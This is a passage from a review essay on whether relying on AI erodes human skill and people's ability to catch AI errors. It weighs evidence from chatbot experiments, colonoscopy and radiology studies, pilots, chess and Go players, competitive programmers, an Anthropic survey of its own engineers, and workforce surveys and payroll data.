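Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles overall. But when the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was lower than when they worked alone, by about 12 percentage points without pay and feedback and about 19 with them. Each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the figures for working alone are rough. The drop may not really have grown with pay and feedback, but there is little sign that it shrank.

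With a 30-second limit, regular users of the chatbot solved 12.1% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, compared with 20.4% without a limit. They weren't clearly more likely to follow wrong advice, but across the experiments, more of the people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then failed to find the right one. A supervisor may need to be able to correct an AI's errors as well as notice them, and these are separate abilities.

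### Doctors given wrong advice

Experts follow wrong advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

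These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they overstate how much harm the wrong advice did. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the same comparison gives a gap of about 40 points, but people with wrong advice scored only 14 points below people working alone. The differences between radiologists are more informative. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced ones were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, which suggests that skill protects people against deference. With only 27 radiologists, the evidence is modest, but if skill does protect people, those who lose it will also become easier for a faulty AI to mislead.

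*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes similar results in other specialties. In an experiment with chest X-rays, clinicians followed wrong advice even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led people to follow its mistakes on hard cases, where their own judgement was presumably least certain.

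Doctors can also underuse AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A diagnosis from a written case is hard to verify, and a doctor who can't tell good advice from bad may ignore both. So besides keeping their own skills and avoiding unwarranted trust, people need to recognise when the AI is more likely to be right.

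Sánchez considers the evidence of harm weaker than the evidence that AI improves detection in medical images. Each harmful effect has been reported only in a single study or in studies with serious design limits, so it remains uncertain how large these effects are in ordinary practice and how long they last.

### Cheap checks and long runs of success

Cheap checking makes people check more in a single decision, whereas high reliability makes them check less over time. Checkable work tends to have both. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain over-reliance as a weighing of costs and benefits, and a simple version of that idea shows how the two effects compete. Checking is worth the effort if

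c < p × L

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, and L is the harm from an undetected error. For simplicity, this assumes that a check always finds the error. Suppose an undetected error costs $1,000. If the AI is wrong one time in five, it is worth spending up to $200 on a check. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, it is worth spending only $1.

For a machine check, c is close to zero, so the check is worth running even if the AI is almost never wrong, and it works just as well when errors are rare. But reading a code change might take a skilled person 15 minutes, however reliable the AI has become. If people follow this rule even roughly, human checking will decline most in work that is checkable enough for AI to become very reliable but still needs an expert to look at the result. People would then get less practice at checking that kind of work,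 although none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether their checking skill would fade.

The rule assumes that people know how often the AI is wrong. A reviewer who approves faulty code often doesn't find out, so their estimate of p may be too low. Some failures to check also aren't choices, such as when a reviewer's mind wanders. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, but a target's frequency still affected their performance more than its reward did.

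Checks that take little effort probably work best when people make one decision at a time and errors are obvious once they look and common enough to keep them suspicious. The maze studies met all these conditions, with sessions of about 20 minutes and an AI that was usually wrong one time in five. People are more likely to become complacent when a system has behaved consistently for a long time and they have other work to do, as when a developer approves an agent's requests all afternoon while writing something else.

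Nobody yet knows how easy checking must be for people to keep doing it at a given level of AI reliability. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't test how reliability changes the benefit of easier checking, and Parasuraman and colleagues varied reliability but not the effort of checking. A study that varied both would require a lot of reviewing, because at an error rate of 1%, each participant would have to review about 2,000 pieces of work to encounter 20 errors.

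### Training, pay and forced first judgements

Experiencing an AI's errors seems to help people more than being warned about them. *Check the box!* (2023), a paper on AI in hiring, cites earlier research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training checked it more afterwards. The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), a warning reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from an AI in a simulated medical task. But the clinicians who read chest X-rays followed wrong advice despite a warning, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

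Paying people for correct answers is a rough stand-in for holding them accountable. It reduced over-reliance in the maze studies. Combined with feedback, it roughly doubled how often people rejected wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiment, though they still followed more than half of it. Doctors and engineers have far more to lose than 20 cents, but they usually learn much later, if ever, that they accepted a bad suggestion. Accountability may therefore reduce over-reliance less in practice than these experiments suggest, especially where nobody traces errors back to the person who approved them.

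Another approach is to make people think before they rely on the AI, either by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait for the AI's explanation. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier research found that such "cognitive forcing" made people accept less of the AI's advice, both wrong and right. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so they may not choose to use them. Unlike warnings and pay, requiring a first answer keeps people practising the work, but it also gives up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

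Rare errors are harder to catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was occasionally giving people a burst of trials with frequent targets and telling them whether they had been right. They then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that at least part of the improvement came from a greater willingness to report a target. A software team could copy this by occasionally giving its reviewers a batch of changes with many planted bugs, followed by the answers. Scattering planted cases through ordinary work may not be enough, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this detected no more cancers than having two people read each scan.

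## Professional performance: colonoscopy, flying, board games and programming contests

Most experiments are too short for an established skill to fade, so better evidence on deskilling should come from professionals who have long worked with automation and then have to work without it. Researchers have studied doctors, pilots, board-game players and competitive programmers in this way. The feedback these groups get is very different. A programmer in a contest learns almost immediately whether a solution works, while a doctor who misses a growth in a patient's bowel may never find out. If quick and complete feedback protects skill, as the reverse hypothesis assumes, the programmers should keep more of their skill than the doctors.

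### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera into the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

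When a doctor removes a growth during a colonoscopy, a pathologist can confirm whether it was an adenoma, but a doctor who misses one usually gets no feedback, much like a code reviewer who approves faulty code. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini et al., 2025) cites an analysis of over 15,000 back-to-back colonoscopies in which the first examination missed 26% of adenomas. About 1% of patients develop bowel cancer within ten years of a colonoscopy, and missed growths account for just over half of these cases. So most misses have no visible consequence, and the others are discovered years later.

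*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. Once introduced, the software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The detection rate fell at all four centres. Overall, it fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

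According to Spadaccini and colleagues, each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate is associated with about 3% less risk of a later cancer. If the six-point drop is real, and the relationship also holds when a doctor's rate falls, the drop would mean about 20% more risk.

But it is far from clear that AI caused the drop. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. Other changes are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for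 reasons nobody recorded, or the doctors may have hurried, which would lower the detection rate whatever their skill. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking.

The results of colonoscopies done with AI make it more plausible that something other than reliance on AI lowered detection. In the second period, these colonoscopies had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the 28.4% the centres had achieved before they had AI. Yet in an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software made up only half of the loss, or perhaps something else, such as healthier patients or shorter examinations,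 lowered detection whether or not AI was used. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that AI may have looked good in some earlier trials partly because doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it. Zhou considers this hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

Another objection, which Margondai and colleagues repeat, is that two other measures did not significantly decline, but this is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is proportionally about as much as the detection rate fell. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of nearly half.

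The drop was also uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. An unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck and tends to fall afterwards, with or without AI. That could explain why the highest rates fell furthest, but it can't easily explain why the average of all 19 doctors fell.

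Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and it would be surprising if people with decades of experience forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. A change in attention is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who have AI shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating".

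An individual doctor would have had trouble noticing the change. By the standard formula, a doctor would need about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A doctor's own detection rate does give some feedback about misses, but very slowly.

### The Norwegian study

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in doctors' performance after AI was removed. The researchers followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more. Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when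 the study began, and the other six had done more than 1,000.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The less experienced group's average rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because the three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, so they pulled the average down less. The odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, is close to 1, meaning almost no change.

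The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish ones. The interval for their odds ratio extends down to 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, so a moderate loss is compatible with both studies.

The difference between the results might also be real, for several reasons. Pedersen and colleagues emphasise timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If AI makes doctors less watchful only while they are used to having it, the effect could have worn off in Norway. This would be good news, because it is easier to restore attention than to rebuild a lost skill.

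The outcome measures may matter just as much. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, most of the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were smaller than 10 mm, and many were 5 mm or less. If doctors come to rely on AI to find the smallest ones, a measure that ignores growths under 5 mm will miss part of the loss. This is compatible with the Polish results, where the detection rate fell but the number of advanced adenomas did not. The Norwegian measure also depends on doctors' own estimates of size, which vary a lot.

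Finally, AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors. Some doctors disliked the sound signal, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use the software effectively. People who ignore a tool have little reason to become dependent on it, so the study provides only weak evidence about experts who do rely on AI.

The main problem with the results for the less experienced doctors is that the study had no comparison group that never had AI. These doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about two years after joining the study. Doctors at that stage might be expected to improve in that time, but these didn't clearly do so. AI may have held them back, or they may already have reached their usual level, so never-skilling remains possible.

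A third study makes the timing explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed colonoscopies for three years at one hospital centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there could switch between working with and without AI, much as in Poland, but detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and showed no significant change among the others. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons.

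These studies provide some evidence that AI can make experienced doctors less watchful, but very little evidence that it makes them forget how to find adenomas. None of the studies randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout, which would be necessary to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes.

### Flying

Pilots get much better feedback on some skills than on others. When they fly by hand, they can see within seconds if the aircraft drifts off its path. But a pilot who has let the computer navigate for years gets no warning that they would now struggle to navigate without it.

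Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator to see which skills they had kept. According to Gan and Gan's summary, pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than they keep the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Margondai and colleagues list the cognitive skills that suffered as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge had warned that both physical and mental skills would deteriorate, but the pilots' manual control seems to have deteriorated less than that warning implied.

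The skill with the quickest feedback, flying by hand, lasted longest, which could support the reverse hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that flying by hand is mostly physical. Gan and Gan cite a review by Arthur and colleagues (1998) in which unused cognitive skills generally decayed faster than physical ones, so flying by hand might have lasted just as well with slower feedback. The result is discouraging for supervising AI under either explanation, because reviewing code or proofs involves no physical skill and is much closer to noticing that an instrument has failed than to steering.

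Long experience does not seem to replace recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot flies an exact path down towards the runway. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that recent experience was related to manual handling. These results are consistent with skill needing regular practice, but neither study assigned pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between pilots who fly a lot and those who don't could explain part of the relationship.

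Regulators have responded by encouraging or requiring practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, advised airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. In 2016 government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation stay proficient in manual flight, and that it was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually.

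Some requirements are stricter. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, about a ninth of full-time hours. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary.

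The landing rule is easy to enforce because landings are easy to count. But landings mainly exercise control of the aircraft, the skill that pilots retained best in the simulator. Hours on shift are also an imperfect measure, because an operator can spend many of them watching a plant run smoothly. The annual test and emergency drills come closer to measuring the ability that matters, noticing and diagnosing a fault. Anyone writing a rule for people who supervise AI would have a similar choice between counting unaided reviews, which is simple, and testing people with planted errors.

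### Chess and Go

Human skill at chess and Go seems to have improved, even though machines play both games better than any human, nobody disputes who has won, and players can use a program to check each move. This suggests that being easy to check isn't enough to make a skill erode.

Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, according to Yao (2026) in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. If one of two equal players gained 11 points, that player's expected score against the other would rise from 50% to about 51.6%. If the gains continued for ten years, it would reach about 65%. Most of the improvement was among lower-rated players, and players at world-champion level gained nothing. Early chess computers were much weaker than the champions, who presumably could learn little from them.

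After the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, professionals could learn from programs stronger than any of them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better decisions.

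Part of the improvement may come from professionals memorizing the openings the program recommends, which would raise their scores on this measure without necessarily making them better at judging unfamiliar positions. Other changes in training could also have contributed, since there is no comparison group of professionals who never had access to AI. But these results offer little evidence of deskilling.

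### Programming contests

Competitive programming looks more like ordinary work with AI, because an assistant can solve the practice problems for contestants. They write short programs to solve well-defined problems, and the contest platform tests each submission and returns a verdict. The work is therefore machine-checkable, and the feedback is nearly as good as possible.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open website for practice and rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 2,480 had also taken part in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both competitions select people through qualifying rounds and hold supervised finals without AI. Codeforces had no rule against AI in contests until September 2024, and nobody can really enforce the current one.

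The website doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use in how people practise. Someone who submits AI-written solutions will probably solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these three measures into one score.

Among users who had not reached either competition, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain of about 300. This difference was close to zero among people who had entered their first rated contest before 2019 and largest among those who had started after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out. Among users who had reached one of the two competitions, the score had no clear relationship to rating gains.

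The ICPC results point the other way. Yao looked at contestants who had started after Copilot's release and measured how far their practice habits had moved in the AI-like direction. Those whose habits had moved one standard deviation further were on teams that solved about 0.12 more problems, where the average was 4.8. This could be chance (p = 0.055), but the difference between this link and the one for contestants who had started before 2019 was somewhat clearer (p = 0.028).

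Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice and learn little, while others use it for hints and explanations but still do the work, and learn more. Qualifying rounds without AI filter out the first group, so AI-like habits are associated with slower progress on the open website but slightly better results among finalists.

This fits the classroom experiment in which a guided tutor prevented the harm that an ordinary chatbot did, but the evidence here is weak. The change in habits did not coincide with the release of Copilot or ChatGPT, and established users didn't change how they practised when ChatGPT appeared. The change also wasn't largest on easy problems, where AI would have been most likely to supply a correct first attempt. So the score may measure something other than AI use. For example, people who practise on problems that are too easy for them would also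 succeed on the first attempt and improve slowly.

The contrast between the two groups on Codeforces also depends on who stayed active. Yao dropped 43% of the users who had reached a competition and 34% of the others because they had practised too little after ChatGPT's release. With the loosest activity requirement, AI-like habits were associated with smaller gains in both groups. Ratings are also relative, so they wouldn't fall if everyone got worse together.

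At most, then, the study shows that some users learned more slowly, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. But if Yao is right about the two groups, the study is a problem for the reverse hypothesis, because everyone on the website gets the same immediate verdicts and these don't protect people who let AI do the practice for them.

A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, found something similar in work that takes an expert to check. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave some practising lawyers AI, which improved their drafts. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. The seniors' result also counts against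 the idea that a few months of AI use must damage an expert's unaided work.

### Why scored games can raise skill

Chess and Go players don't hand over their games to a machine, because tournaments forbid it and winning that way would prove nothing. They have to perform unaided, so it remains worth their while to practise. Yao describes this incentive with a simple condition. A learner will put in the effort if

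V · Pr(z ≥ z̄) − κ > 0

where V is the value of qualifying, z is the learner's unaided skill, z̄ is the level needed to qualify, and κ is the cost of the effort. If nobody ever tests people without AI, the first term disappears and only the cost is left.

Most jobs do not test unaided skill. An employer who wants working software does not directly benefit from a programmer's ability to write it without AI. Skills may erode as a result. In a study of an accounting firm, cited by Yao, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) found that reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks for which they were still responsible. Accounts and chess games are both fairly easy to check, but only the accountants had stopped doing the work themselves.

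This suggests that whether people keep working unaided matters more than how easily the result can be checked. Skill could still erode fastest in checkable work if people delegate more of it than other work, as programmers seem to be doing. But the games are strong evidence that checkable work doesn't inevitably lead to skill loss. They are weaker evidence that programmers and mathematicians will keep their skills, because players compete for its own sake, while most programmers are paid for results.

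The machine's role also matters. In colonoscopy, the software usually marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor can't tell whether they would have found it alone. A chess program that reviews a finished game shows players mistakes they didn't know they had made, which is feedback the doctor doesn't get.

Doctors could use AI in the same way. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study by Sinonquel and colleagues in which doctors examined patients without seeing the software's output, while a second observer monitored it. The additional lesions found by the software raised the detection rate by only 1.1 percentage points, and most were adenomas smaller than 5 mm. This arrangement is expensive because it needs another person in the room. But doctors who work this way keep searching for themselves and can learn immediately what they missed.

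## Surveys, usage data and hiring records

Performance records show how well people work, but only in a few professions. Surveys, logs of AI use and payroll data cover far more people. They can show which work people hand over to AI, which skills they fear losing, and which workers employers have stopped hiring, but they almost never measure what people can do without AI.

### Why usage data can't show skill

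Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Records of AI use reveal a lot about how people apply skills they already have (the stock) and very little about whether they are acquiring new ones (formation). The most extensive public records, the Anthropic Economic Index, draw on over four million conversations. From a conversation, researchers can see the task, the result and roughly how the person used the AI. To measure the effect on skill, they would need

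ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use, and K₁ is what they can do unaided afterwards. Neither is in the logs. A programmer who has forgotten how to write a sorting routine may send the same request as one who could write it in two minutes but can't be bothered.

Sorting conversations by type is of limited help. In a set of 574,740 student conversations, Anthropic classed about 47% as "direct", meaning that the student gave instructions and took the output with little engagement. Fan points out that nobody has shown that this label matches what the experiments tested, though it sounds like use of the answer-giving chatbot that lowered students' marks in the Turkish mathematics exam. Some students may have studied the answer afterwards, and others may only have wanted a bibliography formatted.

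Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to their scores on tests taken without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. Until somebody does this for ordinary chatbots, usage data can show where people may be practising less, but not how this has affected their skills.

### What engineers hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August that year.

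The engineers tended to delegate work they could easily verify. One called Claude amazing "for everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". This supports one step of the direct hypothesis, that people hand over checkable work first. But they also delegated work because it was boring, self-contained or low-stakes, or because it was simple work in an area they didn't know well. People are usually worse at checking work they don't understand, so the work they delegate in unfamiliar areas may be hard for them to check. Delegating such work also doesn't erode an existing skill, though an engineer who has never built a user interface, for example, may now never learn how.

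Engineers generally kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that required knowledge of the organisation or "taste". Many said this boundary kept moving as the models improved. Between February and August, the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The best models available to staff at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the boundary has probably moved a good deal since. If people start delegating design within a year or two of delegating coding, the order may make little difference to which skills they eventually lose.

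It is hard to tell how much practice the engineers gave up. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. An engineer who has Claude build a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand loses no practice at building dashboards. The rise in the share of transcripts about design is similarly weak evidence of lost practice, because people may have been doing just as much design themselves.

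### Engineers on supervising Claude

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but relying on it may erode the coding skills that supervision requires. One engineer worried much more about this than about whether they could do the work alone.

Another engineer described how the loss might happen. Someone who debugs a difficult problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, and in doing so learns how the system works. Claude goes more or less straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less about the rest of the system. A reviewer needs that background knowledge to notice a fault that no test covers. In one case, a security engineer found Claude's proposed solution "really smart in the dangerous way". It was the kind of idea a talented junior might have, and only someone with experience would have recognised the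 problem.

A senior engineer said they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by writing software "the hard way". They said they would have worried more about their skills earlier in their career. The first people to monitor the automated plants Bainbridge described had the same advantage over their successors, because they had learned the work by doing it themselves.

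Not everyone was worried. One engineer admitted to "atrophying" but thought the skills would come back if needed. That may be true of writing code, but it is less reassuring for supervision, because a reviewer needs the skill when a faulty change arrives and may not know that it is faulty. Another engineer doubted that coding would ever go back to how it was before AI, which would make working alone a less important skill. Some occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay sharp.

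All of this is opinion, since Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills. The responses weren't anonymous, and employees were describing their employer's product to their employer. The company acknowledges that they may have exaggerated its benefits. That pressure to be positive makes their worries about skill a little more credible, although concern about supervising AI is a fairly popular opinion at Anthropic. The sample probably isn't typical of the company either. About half of the respondents answered a general invitation, the others were 64 of 207 people whom the researchers contacted directly, and the interviewees were the first 53 to reply. Staff with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part.

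### Confidence at a German university

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, the three-wave survey mentioned earlier, sometimes comes closer to measuring ability, but it is very small. It covered students and academic staff at one institute in Germany over about six months, with 21 people in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some people dropped out and others joined, so differences between waves may partly reflect who answered. The survey also had no comparison group.

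The survey's main evidence on skill is a gap of 4.5 percentage points between people's confidence in solving complex tasks and their confidence in verifying the AI's help. If the underlying percentages are shares of people, they match 14 and 13 people out of 22, so the gap could be a difference of one person.

Participants also answered four mathematics problems, which the researchers marked. Accuracy was 95.2% on a simple percentage problem and 47.8% on an optimisation problem, which required finding the best plan that satisfied several constraints. Participants could use ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure unaided skill, and the difference between them shows only that some problems were harder than others.

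On the hardest problem, confidence that the answer was correct exceeded accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Only people who had used ChatGPT rated their confidence, so the two figures may not describe the same group. Still, the problem illustrates how people can be misled on a highly checkable task. They can easily confirm that a plan satisfies the constraints, but they need some mathematics to confirm that no better plan exists. The survey can't show whether the same people would have been less overconfident before they had AI.

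### Doctors, nurses and patients

In a 2026 survey of American health workers, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly three-quarters of doctors used AI for work at least once a week, up from 38% a year earlier. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) reports that deskilling was also a top concern in a separate survey of 1,692 physicians, described in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

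In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 68% of patients were also concerned about skill loss, nearly the same share as among the nurses, even though patients have almost no way to tell whether their doctor has become worse at working without AI. Much of the concern is therefore probably a general worry about AI rather than a response to losses people have noticed. Wolters Kluwer also sells clinical decision support software, so it has a commercial interest in how clinicians think about AI.

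People may not discover that they have lost a skill until they have to work without the tool. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an earlier study by Rinta-Kahila's team, in which accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost software they had used for more than a decade. A survey taken a month before they lost the software might well have missed this.

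### What employers think is fading

The skills that employers consider at risk are mostly hard to check. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 70 senior executives. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organisations. The executives rated judgement and decision-making as the skill most at risk. They also considered problem framing, creative thinking, causal reasoning, and generating and evaluating solutions vulnerable.

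The training company General Assembly surveyed 510 people in charge of human resources or staff training at large companies in six countries. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 52% of them said AI was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration.

At face value, these answers count against the direct hypothesis, because judgement and communication are much less checkable than coding or bookkeeping. They fit the reverse hypothesis and perhaps the spillover hypothesis. More than half of the BCG executives said junior staff were developing more slowly. Goel and colleagues attribute this partly to AI doing the research, drafting and debugging that used to teach juniors judgement.

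But the surveys are poor evidence of which skills are fading fastest. The ten skills that Goel and colleagues discuss don't include coding, mathematics or any other highly checkable skill, so the executives' ratings can't show whether those skills are declining faster. Respondents in all these surveys also tend to name the skills that matter most in their own work. Engineers worry about code, doctors about clinical skills, executives about judgement and training managers about communication.

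Executives may also be mistaking a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. The symptom they cited most often, by almost 90% of them, was that staff relied on AI's output without challenging it. The experiments on error-catching showed that people can do this while still having the skill to find the mistakes.

The two employer surveys also conflict. BCG's executives considered empathy, active listening and social influence relatively safe, while General Assembly's respondents thought communication and collaboration were already deteriorating. BCG and General Assembly asked different people different questions, so both surveys could be accurate records of opinion. Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can improve communication. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved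 by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

BCG advises companies on how to organise their staff and General Assembly runs training courses, so both can sell services to companies that fear deskilling. This gives them a reason to ask about skills they can help with and to publicise alarming answers, though it doesn't make the figures false. BCG's sample is also small. Even if the 70 executives were a random sample, the figure of one half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

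Goel and colleagues describe some remedies that resemble the experiments in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. At Shell, for example, junior staff must frame a problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. BCG reports better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no measurements.

### Who is no longer hired

Payroll records are much better evidence than opinions, though they measure jobs instead of skills. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young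 workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them at a higher rate.

France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But terminations also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

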